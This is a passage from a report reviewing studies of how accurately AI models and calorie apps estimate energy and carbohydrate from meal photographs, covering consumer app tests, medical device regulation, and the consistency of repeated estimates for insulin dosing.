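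With so few meals, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Suppose the errors on single meals have a standard deviation of 200 kcal. With 20 meals, the average bias would have to exceed about 94 kcal to be significant (2.09 × 200 / √20). This threshold rises with the standard deviation, so a larger bias can go unnoticed in a model whose errors vary more.

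None of these studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026. These models may well do better, especially at recognising foods and using size cues, but a photograph still doesn't show oil that has soaked into the food.

| Study | Models | Photographs and reference values | Energy error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridolfsson and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52, weighed | Mean 36%, 36% and 64% | Lower as portions grow; Gemini high on average |
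| O’Hara and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 114, weighed | Weight off by 28% on average | Weight too low for medium and large meals; energy +0.1% |
| Hiroshima hospital meals | Best three of ten tools | 15, weighed | Mean under 50 kcal | Energy −1% to −3%; fat +24% to +30% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, ordinary and customised | 714, weighed food records | Averages within 10–20% | Not given |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | 78, weighed | 41–42% of total energy | Not given |
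| Nakagawa and Yamamoto, June | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 691 Japanese dishes, recipes; 1,463 American meals, food records | Median 35–36% and 33–34% | Not given |
| Nakagawa and Yamamoto, September | Six models | 887 Japanese dishes and 1,272 American meals, same types of reference | Standard deviation 181 kcal | +35 kcal Japanese, −13 kcal American |
| Food-item verification | Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 | Nutrition5k and ACETADA, weighed | Mean 119–139 and 166–168 kcal | Not given |
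| Puell and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20, weighed | Wide spread on single meals | No significant bias |

The percentages are not directly comparable. A few very bad estimates raise a mean but hardly change a median, and an error measured as a share of total energy gives large meals more weight. The table therefore doesn't show how much models have improved since 2024. Measuring that would require testing old and new models on the same meals.

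### Which nutrients and meals are hardest

Percentage errors are usually smaller for energy than for the nutrients that supply it, partly because overestimating one nutrient can offset underestimating another in the calorie total. In Gothenburg, ChatGPT's average errors were 36% for energy, 48% for carbohydrate, 52% for fat and 61% for protein.

A single mistake nearly doubled Claude's average carbohydrate error over the 52 photographs, from about 39% to 73%. Claude misidentified a plate of scrambled eggs as pasta and overestimated its carbohydrate by 1,788%.

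In most of the newer tests, fat was harder to estimate than protein or carbohydrate, and the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The tools overestimated fat in the Hiroshima meals, perhaps because their estimates reflected ordinary recipes and the hospital cooked with less fat. Salt is even harder to estimate in American meals because seasoning is practically invisible.

The figures in a single answer are often consistent with each other even when they are wrong. For 80% of the Japanese dishes, Sonnet's calorie figure was within 10 kcal of the total calculated from its own protein, fat and carbohydrate figures. A user who checks this arithmetic won't detect a wrong portion size, because it changes every figure by the same proportion.

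The effects of cuisine and portion size are hard to separate, because the Japanese photographs showed single small dishes and the American ones showed whole meals. The different biases may therefore have little to do with cuisine. The same error in kilocalories is also a larger percentage of a small dish. Opus's median percentage error was slightly higher for the Japanese dishes, but its mean error was lower, at 82 kcal compared with 111 kcal for the American meals.

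### How dietitians do on the same photographs

Dietitians have trouble with photographs too. O'Hara and colleagues asked seven dietitians for quick estimates of the 38 medium-sized meals, without looking anything up. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters give the same figures and near 0 when they barely agree. Among the dietitians and ChatGPT together, it was 0.67 for protein, 0.56 for energy and 0.31 for carbohydrate. Leaving ChatGPT out made no significant difference, so the dietitians disagreed with one another about as much as with the model. However, only one of them used photographs at work, and three never estimated carbohydrate.

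Agreement is also different from accuracy. Nakagawa and Yamamoto cite an American study that did measure accuracy. Dietetics students and interns correctly identified about 80% of foods in meal photographs but judged only 38% of portions to within 10% of the true weight. An earlier study that Fridolfsson and colleagues cite found average errors of 46 g for GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and 49 g for dietitians. It seems that both people and models can usually name the food but often misjudge how much there is.

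The dietitians in Hiroshima did much better. Ten of them, each with over five years of hospital experience, saw only the photographs. Their average energy bias was −0.8%, and their average fat bias was under 5%, far smaller than the AI tools'. But hospital dietitians probably know how hospital kitchens cook and how many calories a standard meal contains. Averaging ten people's estimates also lets high ones offset low ones. A single dietitian estimating a patient's home-cooked dinner would have neither advantage.

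### How good averages hide bad estimates

Many studies judge these systems by correlation, which measures how closely estimates rise and fall with the true values, or by average bias. Both can look good when the estimates for single meals are poor. Here are two hypothetical apps:

| Meal | Reference (kcal) | App A (kcal) | App B (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 180 | 450 |
| 2 | 450 | 270 | 300 |
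| 3 | 600 | 360 | 750 |
| 4 | 750 | 450 | 600 |
| 5 | 900 | 540 | 900 |
| **Correlation with reference** | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Bias** | | −240 | 0 |
| **MAE** | | 240 | 120 |

App A has a perfect correlation, yet every estimate is 40% too low. App B has no bias and a correlation that most researchers would call strong, but it is wrong by 150 kcal on four meals out of five. It also estimates more calories for meal 1 than for meal 2, although meal 2 has more.

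ChatGPT's results in Gothenburg resemble App B's. Its estimates were on average 10 kcal too low, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean error from −53 to +33 kcal. The interval extends 43 kcal either side of the mean, which with 52 photographs implies that the errors on single photographs had a standard deviation of about 154 kcal (43 × √52 / 2.01). If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 310 kcal too low and 290 kcal too high. The average meal in the study had about 400 kcal.

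In the September study by Nakagawa and Yamamoto, the Japanese-dietitian prompt brought the median estimate from 8% too high to within 1% of the reference. The errors remained about as spread out as before, with a standard deviation close to 180 kcal.

Correlation also depends on the choice of meals. If a test includes both a biscuit and a roast dinner, even a crude app will rank most of the meals correctly. If all the meals are about the same size, the same app will have a much lower correlation, even if its errors in kilocalories are the same.

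In *Validity and accuracy of artificial intelligence-based dietary intake assessment methods*, Cofre, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 studies published up to 2024, none of them on general chatbots. Correlations for energy ranged from 0.20 to 0.97, and six studies reported figures above 0.7. But only three studies used weighed food as the reference. The study with the 0.97 correlation compared its system with dietitians' visual estimates, so it shows that two ways of judging food by eye agree closely. The reviewers found a moderate risk of bias in eight studies. They call the methods "promising, reliable and valid", which is too generous for anyone who needs to know what is in a particular meal.

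Good averages and rankings are enough for some purposes. A researcher comparing the diets of two large groups can tolerate random errors on single meals, provided that the bias is small or similar in both groups. But a person dosing insulin for dinner relies on the estimate for that one meal, so averaging over many meals doesn't reduce the error in the dose.

### What tidy photographs leave out

In most of these studies, the researchers controlled the camera, the lighting and the plate. The Gothenburg meals were photographed on a white plate with the foods in separate sections, the vegetables always nearest the camera and cutlery beside the plate. The 52 photographs showed variations on 12 basic dishes. Photographs like these make it easier to compare models, but users also photograph partly eaten meals, mixed dishes such as curry, and food in dim restaurants.

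Mu and colleagues measured how much such a change can affect accuracy. They trained a specialised network on Nutrition5k, whose pictures all come from a camera fixed above the plate. On new pictures from the same collection, the network's calorie error was 17%, half that of the best large general model tested. On the researchers' own phone photographs, the network's error rose to 53%, and all three large general models did better. The general models' errors were about the same on both sets, presumably because those models had been trained on far more varied pictures. A specialised app's accuracy in the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in a kitchen.

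Even general models seem to identify food less well outside the studio. ChatGPT-4 identified 85% of the foods in the Irish photographs, while GPT-4o identified 59% in the Taiwanese ones. The comparison is rough because the cuisines and scoring differed, but Chen and colleagues also list poorly visible food, badly worded prompts and invented items among the common causes of error.

Tests on existing photographs also don't measure how people use an app. Users may forget to photograph a snack, go back for a second helping or accept a wrong food name without checking it. They may also correct the app's mistakes, which would make it more accurate than these tests suggest.

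The prompts used by O'Hara et al. and Puell et al. asked for a single figure and ruled out a range, which limited how the models could express uncertainty. ChatGPT sometimes added a warning anyway. For one of the Irish meals, it noted that its calorie figure assumed a thin layer of butter.

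## Consumer calorie apps: accuracy, presentation and regulation

Many calorie apps are built on the same general models that researchers test directly. Cal AI, for example, uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI and retrieves information from food databases, according to TechCrunch's *Photo calorie app Cal AI, downloaded over a million times*. One of its founders told TechCrunch that different models do better with different foods. App developers also write the prompt, choose the food table and decide what users can correct, so an app's accuracy can differ from that of the underlying model tested alone.

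### The NIH test of four apps

The most rigorous test of apps on sale comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers there ran standardised photographs of 102 meals through MyFitnessPal, Lose It!, Cal AI and Appediet, according to Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026). The meals came from a feeding study they were already running to compare a ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrate and high in fat, with a standard one. A research kitchen prepared the meals and weighed every ingredient to 0.1 g. Olivia Charles, a research trainee at the NIH, presented the results at the American Society for Nutrition's annual meeting in July 2026.

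According to epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026), all four apps tested underestimated the calories in meals that averaged 918 kcal and ranged from 592 to 1,211 kcal. The most accurate app fell short by an average of about 250 kcal per meal (27% of the average meal) and the least accurate by nearly 345 kcal (38%). Someone who ate three average meals in a day would take in about 2,750 kcal, but the apps would show between 1,720 and 2,000 kcal.

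Fat accounts for most of the shortfall. Each app underestimated fat by about 30 g per meal, the amount in a little over two tablespoons of oil. At 9 kcal per gram, that is 270 kcal, more than the best app's whole shortfall and over three-quarters of the worst app's. This error is expected because cooking fat is largely invisible in a photograph. In a follow-up analysis of more than 200 additional meals, the apps did worse on the ketogenic meals, which the researchers attribute to the extra fat.

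Carbohydrate estimates were better. Two of the apps had no statistically significant carbohydrate error, and carbohydrate was the only nutrient for which the apps were reasonably consistent from meal to meal. This is encouraging for people who count carbohydrate, but an app with a small average error can still make large errors on single meals.

MyFitnessPal and Lose It! were more accurate on the higher-calorie meals than on the lower-calorie ones. The general models tested in Gothenburg and Ireland showed nearly the opposite pattern, underestimating larger portions by more. But the NIH meals also differed in fat content, so their calories are not a reliable measure of portion size.

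The study is a conference abstract and has not been peer reviewed by a journal. Its meals all came from one kitchen, and the researchers calculated the nutrient values from weighed ingredients and food composition tables. Neither limitation could easily explain a shortfall of a third. However, the photographs were standardised, and the apps made their estimates without a user's help. Aaron Hengist, one of the NIH researchers, directed his warning at people who use the apps "without adjusting the portions or entering the amounts of food".

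epocrates advises clinicians to treat the intake that an app reports as a floor. That is reasonable for a patient's average over several weeks with one of these four apps. It is less safe for a single meal, because the errors varied a lot, and it does not carry over to every app. In *Validity of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Application to Identify Foods*, an older pilot study, the Openfit app estimated an average of 826 kcal for 48 weighed meals that really averaged 577 kcal. It was 43% too high. Its estimates were also almost unrelated to the true content, which explained only 3% of their variation.

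### The Sydney tests of 2024

Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) at the University of Sydney tested an earlier generation of apps on a wider range of cuisines in *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging*. They photographed 16 foods and 6 drinks from a Western and an Asian menu and uploaded the pictures to seven apps. Of the 39 food components pictured, MyFitnessPal identified 97%, Fastic 92%, HealthifyMe 90% and Foodvisor 87%, while Lose It! and FatSecret each identified 46%. The scoring was generous to apps that recognised a whole dish. An app that named bibimbap, a Korean rice dish, received credit for all six of its main components, including the chilli paste.

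Only four of the seven apps estimated calories automatically, and those that recognized foods well did not always estimate their calories well. For foods and drinks with a single component, the average difference from the reference was −3% for MyFitnessPal, +8% for HealthifyMe, +44% for Fastic and −47% for Foodvisor. The apps overestimated the calories in a boiled egg by 5% to 37%, even though boiled eggs have no hidden ingredients and vary little in size.

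Mixed dishes were harder for the apps to assess. MyFitnessPal underestimated eggs on toast by 35% because it left out the butter, and Foodvisor underestimated the same plate by 73%. MyFitnessPal found all four components of a beef and vegetable stir-fry, and Foodvisor found three. None of the apps could identify the components of beef pho (a Vietnamese noodle soup) or pearl milk tea. Estimates for the tea were up to 76% too low. The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address accuracy, cultural diversity* (2024) gives an overestimate of 49% for the pho, but the paper's text groups the soup with the underestimates. The apps may have erred in both directions.

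These figures are based on one photograph per dish, so they are examples of what can go wrong and cannot be used to rank the apps. They may also be out of date, because the researchers used version 24.10 of MyFitnessPal and the App Store now offers version 26.46.

The same study also tested manual logging, which can be compared with the NIH result. The researchers typed three-day food records into 16 apps and compared the daily totals with those from professional dietetic software. On average, the apps' totals were about 250 kcal too high for the Western diet, 360 kcal too low for the Asian diet and 225 kcal too low for a diet based on Australian guidelines. Manual logging was off by roughly as much in a day as the photo features were in a single meal. This comparison understates the errors of manual logging, because the researchers knew every food and amount, while ordinary users forget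 foods and misjudge portions. Averaging over 16 apps also hides larger errors in some of them.

A different test, using doubly labelled water, can also catch food that users forget to record. The water contains harmless isotopes, and the rate at which they leave the body shows how much energy a person has burned. *When Digital Health Falls Short* used this method to check the photo app SNAQ in women with obesity, and its full title reports "limited validity". The errors come from missed snacks as well as bad estimates, so the test reflects real use more closely but does not isolate the image analysis.

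### What users see and what they can correct

The apps usually list each food with its amount and give a single total for calories and for each main nutrient. The App Store listings for Cal AI, MyFitnessPal and SnapCalorie do not mention calorie ranges or confidence scores.

Many apps let users correct the results. RP Strength's *Diet Coach App Update (1.55.0)* introduces a scanner that turns a photograph into a list of ingredients that the user can adjust, swap or scale. According to a guide by Passio, which sells food-recognition software, MyFitnessPal's Meal Scan offers alternative food names when the first one is wrong, but the portion still needs checking. SnapCalorie lets users add a voice note such as "pan-fried in olive oil". But most of the six apps that a reviewer compared for FeastGood's *Testing The Meal Scan Accuracy For 6 Popular Nutrition Apps* did not allow the portion editing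 that SnapCalorie did.

Some companies acknowledge the limits of their estimates on their help pages. AlterMe, a fitness app, tells users that it may not fully count cooking oils, mixed-in sauces and toppings hidden under other food, and suggests putting a fork in the picture for scale. FDDB's *How accurate is the calculation of calories and nutritional values* warns that the values may not match the actual amount, especially for unclear images and complex dishes. These warnings are sound, but they apply to photographs in general and not to the particular estimate on the screen.

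User corrections help some apps much more than others. In *Nutrient and Food Group Prediction*, a validation study of the Japanese app CALO mama, the automatic estimates matched the reference for 11 of 30 nutrients. After manual adjustment, they matched for 29. Openfit improved much less. User adjustments reduced its average overestimate from 249 to 193 kcal and the standard deviation of its errors from 485 to 397 kcal.

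Users can correct an estimate only as well as they know the meal. MacroFactor, whose app also estimates meals from photographs, gives the example of the AI underestimating the rice on a plate, and says that a more experienced logger will probably notice. Beginners may miss the error, and they have the most reason to rely on the app's figure.

Even when a user corrects an entry, the app's estimate can remain wrong. A reviewer for The Verge measured out a 355 kcal breakfast, and the fitness app Ladder estimated it at 780 kcal. According to Slashdot's summary of the test, *AI Nutrition Tracking Stinks*, the protein, fat and carbohydrate figures were still wrong after the reviewer entered the exact brands and amounts. The test covered only one breakfast in late 2025, so it is weak evidence of Ladder's usual accuracy.

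### Advertised and measured accuracy

Cal AI's creators told TechCrunch that the app was 90% accurate. This could mean that it names nine foods in ten correctly, that nine in ten of its estimates fall within some margin, or that its average error is 10%. A 10% error would be about 92 kcal on a typical NIH meal, but the app's measured bias was at least 250 kcal, and the average error cannot be smaller than the bias. The claim could still be true of food identification, but an app can identify foods well and estimate their calories poorly, as MyFitnessPal's results in Sydney show.

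Cal AI gives no accuracy figure in its current App Store listing. It advertises a nutritional breakdown from a snapshot and states in the notes, "We do not offer medical advice." It also asks users to treat recommendations as suggestions and to consult a professional before starting a new calorie plan. The listing includes an offer of help to people who want their "dream body", and the app's age rating is 9+.

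MyFitnessPal makes a more modest claim for its photo feature, which it lists with barcode scanning and voice logging under "faster calorie counting", a fair description of what a photograph offers. *MyFitnessPal Buys Teens’ Calorie App After 15M Downloads in 2 Years* (Ekpotu, 2026) reports that the company announced its purchase of Cal AI on 2 March 2026. Two of the four apps in the NIH test therefore now have the same owner.

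SnapCalorie makes the strongest accuracy claims. Its listing calls it "the most accurate calorie tracker, period" and precise enough for users to "trust your deficit" (the gap between calories eaten and calories burned), but gives no error figure. The listing cites the company's Nutrition5k study of 5,000 dishes and describes SnapCalorie as the only nutrition tracker with peer-reviewed research behind it, although CALO mama also has a published validation study.

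Good results on Nutrition5k may not carry over to photographs users take at home. The network that Mu and colleagues trained on it was far less accurate on ordinary phone photographs. SnapCalorie's current system may do much better, particularly on iphones with a depth sensor, but the NIH study did not include it, so there is no comparable measurement to check its claim against. FeastGood's reviewer found SnapCalorie good on a bowl of oatmeal with toppings, although the app estimated the oats at 187 kcal instead of 150 and missed the protein powder stirred into them.

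### When an app becomes a medical device

No regulator has to approve the accuracy of an ordinary calorie app before it goes on sale. Li and colleagues note that bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have traditionally not overseen the quality of health apps that are not medical devices. Health services in the UK and the Australian state of Victoria have at times reviewed apps for the public but did not continue. General consumer law forbids misleading advertising, including claims about accuracy, but it is usually applied after a product is on the market.

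Medical device law is stricter, and in the US, the EU and the UK, whether it applies depends on the product's intended purpose. Regulators infer that purpose mainly from what the manufacturer says in labels, instructions and advertising. Two apps that run the same model could therefore have different legal status if one company markets its app as a food diary and the other markets its app as help with insulin.

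In the US, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's guidance on mobile medical applications lists dietary logs and calorie counters as examples of software outside its device rules. The agency's general wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, covers low-risk products. It counts a claim to help with weight management as a wellness claim, but not a claim to treat obesity or an eating disorder.

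The FDA does regulate software that calculates an insulin dose for a patient as a device, and reviews it before sale. Makers of these calculators cannot rely on the exemption for clinical decision support, because Congress limited it to software for health professionals. Another guidance document, which the FDA revised in January 2026, covers that exemption. The FDA generally chooses not to enforce device requirements for low-risk software that helps people with diabetes keep track of their condition without suggesting specific treatment.

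The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise excludes software for "life-style and well-being purposes". Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class of software that does count as a device. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Severe hypoglycaemia can kill, so the manufacturer of a dosing app would have difficulty justifying class IIa.

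Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, but Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and contain no equivalent of Rule 11. Much medical software in Great Britain therefore falls into class I, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), does not normally treat general fitness and wellbeing apps as devices, but under its guidance, software that calculates doses usually counts as one. It also does not accept a disclaimer that a product is "not a medical device" if the company makes medical claims elsewhere.

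The likely outcomes for four kinds of app are as follows. Actual decisions depend on the details of each product.

| What the company sells | US | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie log for weight management | Not a device | Not a device | Not normally a device |
| Food log for people with diabetes, with no treatment advice | Often no active enforcement | Depends on the stated purpose | Depends on the stated purpose |
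| Carbohydrate estimates advertised for setting insulin doses | Probably a device | Probably a device, class IIa or higher | Probably a device |
| Insulin dose calculator | Device, reviewed before sale | Device, usually above class IIa | Device |

Adding features can bring an app closer to being classed as a medical device. MyFitnessPal now lets users log doses of GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, and set reminders to take them. An app that records a dose chosen by a doctor is much less likely to count as a medical device than one that calculates the dose.

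The rules leave a gap when a user takes a figure from one product and enters it into another. A person with type 1 diabetes can read a carbohydrate figure from a wellness app and type it into an approved dose calculator. If that figure is too high, the calculator will recommend too much insulin even though its arithmetic is correct. The regulator has reviewed the calculator, but nobody has had to show that the carbohydrate figure is accurate. The same is true of a figure from a general chatbot whose maker does not offer it for dosing. Li and colleagues warn of this danger even with manual logging apps, some of which overstated carbohydrate's share of energy by up to 20% in their test. They say such errors could cause hypoglycaemia in patients who use the figures to calculate insulin.

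## Repeated estimates of the same meal

Most accuracy tests record one answer per photograph, so they cannot show whether the app would give the same figure again. Researchers test this by submitting one photograph many times, or by photographing one meal in different ways, and comparing the answers. This does not require a weighed reference value, but without one the test measures only precision.

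### Why the answers differ

A vision-language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, such as a short word or a number. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The closer T is to zero, the more often the software picks the most likely token.

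Developers who want consistent answers set a very low temperature, but answers can still vary when two options are almost equally likely. Suppose a model is estimating the grams of rice on a plate and, at a temperature of 1, gives "180" a probability of 52% and "250" a probability of 48%. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds in favor of "180" become (0.52/0.48)¹⁰⁰, or about 3,000 to 1. If the probabilities are instead 50.5% and 49.5%, the odds are only about 7 to 1, and the model will still write "250" roughly one time in eight. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different weight for the rice changes the carbohydrate and calorie figures that follow.

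Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, note that some randomness remains even at settings meant to remove it. One known cause is rounding. An online service processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the computer adds numbers inside the model. Because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two possible next words score almost equally, that difference can change which one the model picks.

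The photograph is the other source of variation. Lowering the camera or moving the dishes on the table changes the pixels the model receives. A lower angle may add useful information, such as how high the rice is piled. But the food is the same, so if two estimates differ, at least one of them is wrong.

### Separating the two sources

Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of variation. Take two photographs of the same meal, A and B. Let YA and YB be single estimates from each, μA and μB the averages over many requests, and D the difference YA − YB. The average of D² is then:

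E[D²] = (μA − μB)² + Var(YA) + Var(YB)

This follows because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of D is μA − μB, and its variance is the sum of the two variances because the requests are independent. The first term, (μA − μB)², is the between-image variability, which comes from the change of photograph. The other two terms, the variances, make up the within-image variability, which comes from randomness in the model.

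Suppose a model's carbohydrate estimates average 60 g for photograph A, with a standard deviation of 4 g, and 72 g for photograph B, with a standard deviation of 3 g:

E[D²] = (60 − 72)² + 4² + 3² = 144 + 16 + 9 = 169

Two estimates of the meal, one from each photograph, typically differ by 13 g (√169). The change of photograph alone accounts for 12 g (√144) and the model's randomness alone for 5 g (√25). The squares of these two parts add up to the square of the total, as in the error budget. To compare meals of different sizes, the researchers divided each figure by the average estimate for the meal. The average for this meal is 66 g, so the typical difference is about 20%.

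The researchers used 20 pairs of photographs from people who had taken part in earlier clinical trials. Ten pairs differed in camera angle and the other ten in the arrangement of the dishes. The researchers sent each photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and 60 times to GPT-5.1, each time as a new request with the same prompt and the least random settings. They asked for energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat, fibre and salt, and gave no context except that the meal was eaten in Japan.

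Repeated estimates from a single photograph varied about as much with GPT-5.1 as with GPT-4o, but the newer model's estimates changed more between the two photographs of a meal. GPT-4o's estimates changed more when the dishes were rearranged than when the camera angle changed, while GPT-5.1's changed substantially in both cases. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.1 is more sensitive to small visual details, but did not test this.

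For both models, energy estimates varied least in relative terms. Salt and fibre estimates varied greatly even for the same photograph. A photograph gives little evidence of either, so the researchers think these estimates are guesses from a wide range of plausible values.

Wang and colleagues did not compare any estimate with the true contents of a meal, and they say their conclusions concern only precision. GPT-5.1 may therefore be more accurate than GPT-4o even though its estimates vary more. Some of GPT-4o's consistency could come from keeping its estimates close to typical portions.

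### The 27,000-query experiment

Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* (April 2026) describes a preprint with a larger set of repeated queries. The author, Tim Street, runs the Diabettech website and has type 1 diabetes, according to AI Productivity's *AI Carb Counting Fails Consistency Test Across 27,000 Queries*. He sent 13 phone photographs of real meals to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for a total of 26,904 queries.

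Each model received each photograph between 495 and 561 times at a temperature of 0.01, according to the methods section as quoted by the Hacker News user YeGoblynQueenne. Street adapted the prompt from iAPS, an open-source automated insulin delivery system that people with diabetes install themselves. He converted grams of carbohydrate to insulin at one unit per 10 grams. In the table, the swing is the gap between a model's highest and lowest estimates for one photograph, in units of insulin.

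| Model | Median CV | Median swing (units) | Largest swing (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 2.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 | 42.9 |

Claude's estimates varied far less than the other models', but its highest and lowest estimates for one photograph were still 136 g apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest range, from 55 to 484 g for a photograph of paella. Street had no reference value for the paella, so the most accurate of those estimates cannot be determined from this experiment.

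Swings exaggerate the variation a user is likely to see, because they measure the gap between the highest and lowest of about 500 answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, that gap is about six standard deviations. For a 60 g meal, a CV of 11% means a standard deviation of 6.6 g and a swing of about 40 g, or 4 units. Two answers picked at random would differ by about 7 g on average, or 0.7 units. The CV is therefore a better guide to everyday use, although a user who sees one answer cannot tell whether it is typical or extreme.

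### The cheese sandwich

One of the simplest foods in the experiment was a cheese sandwich. Its two thick slices of white bread had 20 g of carbohydrate each, according to the packet, and the cheese added almost none, so the reference value was 40 g. Claude and both Gemini models estimated about 28 g. Claude's CV over 510 queries was 0.3%, and every one of its answers was about 12 g too low. GPT-5.4's answers varied widely and averaged 74 g, which is 34 g too high.

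The three models that agreed may have assumed ordinary slices, since 28 g is 14 g per slice. Their agreement is also weaker evidence because two of the three come from Google. A user who checked Claude's answer by asking it again, or by asking Gemini, would have become more confident in a wrong figure.

The models' food identifications have the same problem. Street found identification errors for 8 of the 13 photographs, and models repeated some of them in every answer. Claude called a Bakewell tart a Linzer torte in all 510 queries. Three of the models always called a crema catalana a crème brûlée, but these desserts are nearly the same, so that mistake should hardly affect the carbohydrate estimate. In 17.4% of its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed deli meat that wasn't in the cheese sandwich. Sliced meat contains little carbohydrate, so this error would matter more to someone counting calories.

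### Insulin errors at a ratio of 1:10

Street had reference values for nine photographs, but they varied in quality. Two came from packet labels and three from weighed portions. He estimated the portions for three more and judged the churros entirely by eye. The four restaurant dishes, including the paella, had no reference value.

He calculated insulin errors for the five photographs with labels or weights: the cheese sandwich, soup with bread, a Bakewell tart, a cookie and a breakfast burrito. None of Claude's answers would have changed the dose by more than 2 units, but 37% of GPT-5.4's and 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% of answers would have caused an error of more than 5 units, which Diabettech associates with severe hypoglycaemia. Its worst answer, an estimate of about 147 g of carbohydrate for a meal with 34 g, would have added 11.3 units of insulin.

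These shares do not measure the risk per meal in daily life, because each photograph supplies about a fifth of the answers and one difficult food can dominate a model's result. GPT-5.4's answers for the five foods were too high by an average of 1.2 units, or 12 g. The sandwich accounts for 6.8 g of that (34 / 5), more than half. All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors above 5 units could also have come from a single photograph. The models might have ranked differently on five other foods.

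The widest swings come from all 13 photographs and are differences between two answers, such as the 42.9 units for the paella. Only the 11.3 units are a dose error, because they are the difference between an answer and a reference value.

### Confidence scores

The prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each food, and the models always supplied one. The scores barely tracked accuracy:

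| Model | Average confidence | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | −0.14 |

The strongest of these correlations explains only 3% of the variation (0.17² = 0.03). Claude's confidence score was about 0.80 for both the cookie and the sandwich, but its average error was 1.9 g for the cookie and 12 g for the sandwich. When Claude's score was above 0.85, its average error was 17.3 g, compared with 9.1 g when the score was lower. An app that hid Claude's low-confidence estimates would therefore have kept the ones that were less accurate on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 86% of foods a score above 0.9.

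Claude did give its lowest average score, 0.65, to the churros, the food it misidentified most. The scores may therefore reflect confidence in the food's identity more than in its amount. However, 500 answers about one photograph provide little evidence about other foods. The experiment also had only nine reference values, so it shows that the scores failed on these meals but not how well they would work in general.

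### Objections to the experiment

Several readers pointed out that Street did not ask people to make estimates from the same photographs. They argued that without this comparison, nobody can say that the models are less safe than human estimates. Street replied that many studies have already shown people to be inaccurate, but that people's estimates vary less, and that users tend to trust a model's figure without question. The claim that people are inaccurate is well supported, but the experiment has no data on whether their estimates vary less. Testing that would require showing the same people the same photographs on different days.

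The company Carbsnap compared the accuracy of AI and people using over 12,000 of its own carbohydrate estimates. The AI came closer to the reference value than non-dietitians 70% of the time, and its average error was 9 g lower. It came closer than dietitians 54% of the time, although the dietitians had a lower median error. Carbsnap has a commercial interest in the result, but other studies have also found that untrained people make large errors. A model could therefore be more accurate than many users on average and still occasionally give an answer that they would never have reached themselves.

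Other readers objected that the models received no context. One said that he always names the brand and gets accurate answers, and another said that he uses a single plate whose size and volume he has measured. Street replied that he had done what many people do, but agreed that a photograph alone is not enough. The objection has good support, since ChatGPT-5's errors fell sharply when Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues also gave it ingredients and amounts.

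In July 2025, an earlier test on the same site, Diabettech's *In Conversation with…. Carb Counting with AI*, used six chatbots to estimate the carbohydrate in a large bakery cookie from a photograph. Perplexity's first range was 7 to 22 g and ChatGPT's was 55 to 65 g. Once the chatbots were told that the cookie weighed 105 g, all their estimates fell between 45 and 74 g. The weight brought the different models' estimates closer together, but each chatbot answered only once at each stage, so the test doesn't show whether it makes a single model's estimates more consistent.

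A third objection is that the iAPS prompt requires a number for every food, which leaves no room for a refusal or a question. The chatbots in the 2025 test could answer freely, and nearly all of them warned that a photograph was not enough for a precise count. Gemini at first declined to give a figure for the cookie, and both Gemini and Claude refused to recommend a dose. The format therefore explains why warnings were missing from Street's results. But an app that calculates insulin needs a number, and Street took his prompt from software that people use with insulin pumps.

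Models still gave conflicting estimates when they were free to answer in words. For a bowl of ice cream and crumbled cake, Grok estimated 20 to 30 g and Gemini 70 to 110 g. The ranges do not overlap, so at least one is wrong. Researchers have studied this problem more systematically by testing error ranges on unfamiliar kinds of photograph.

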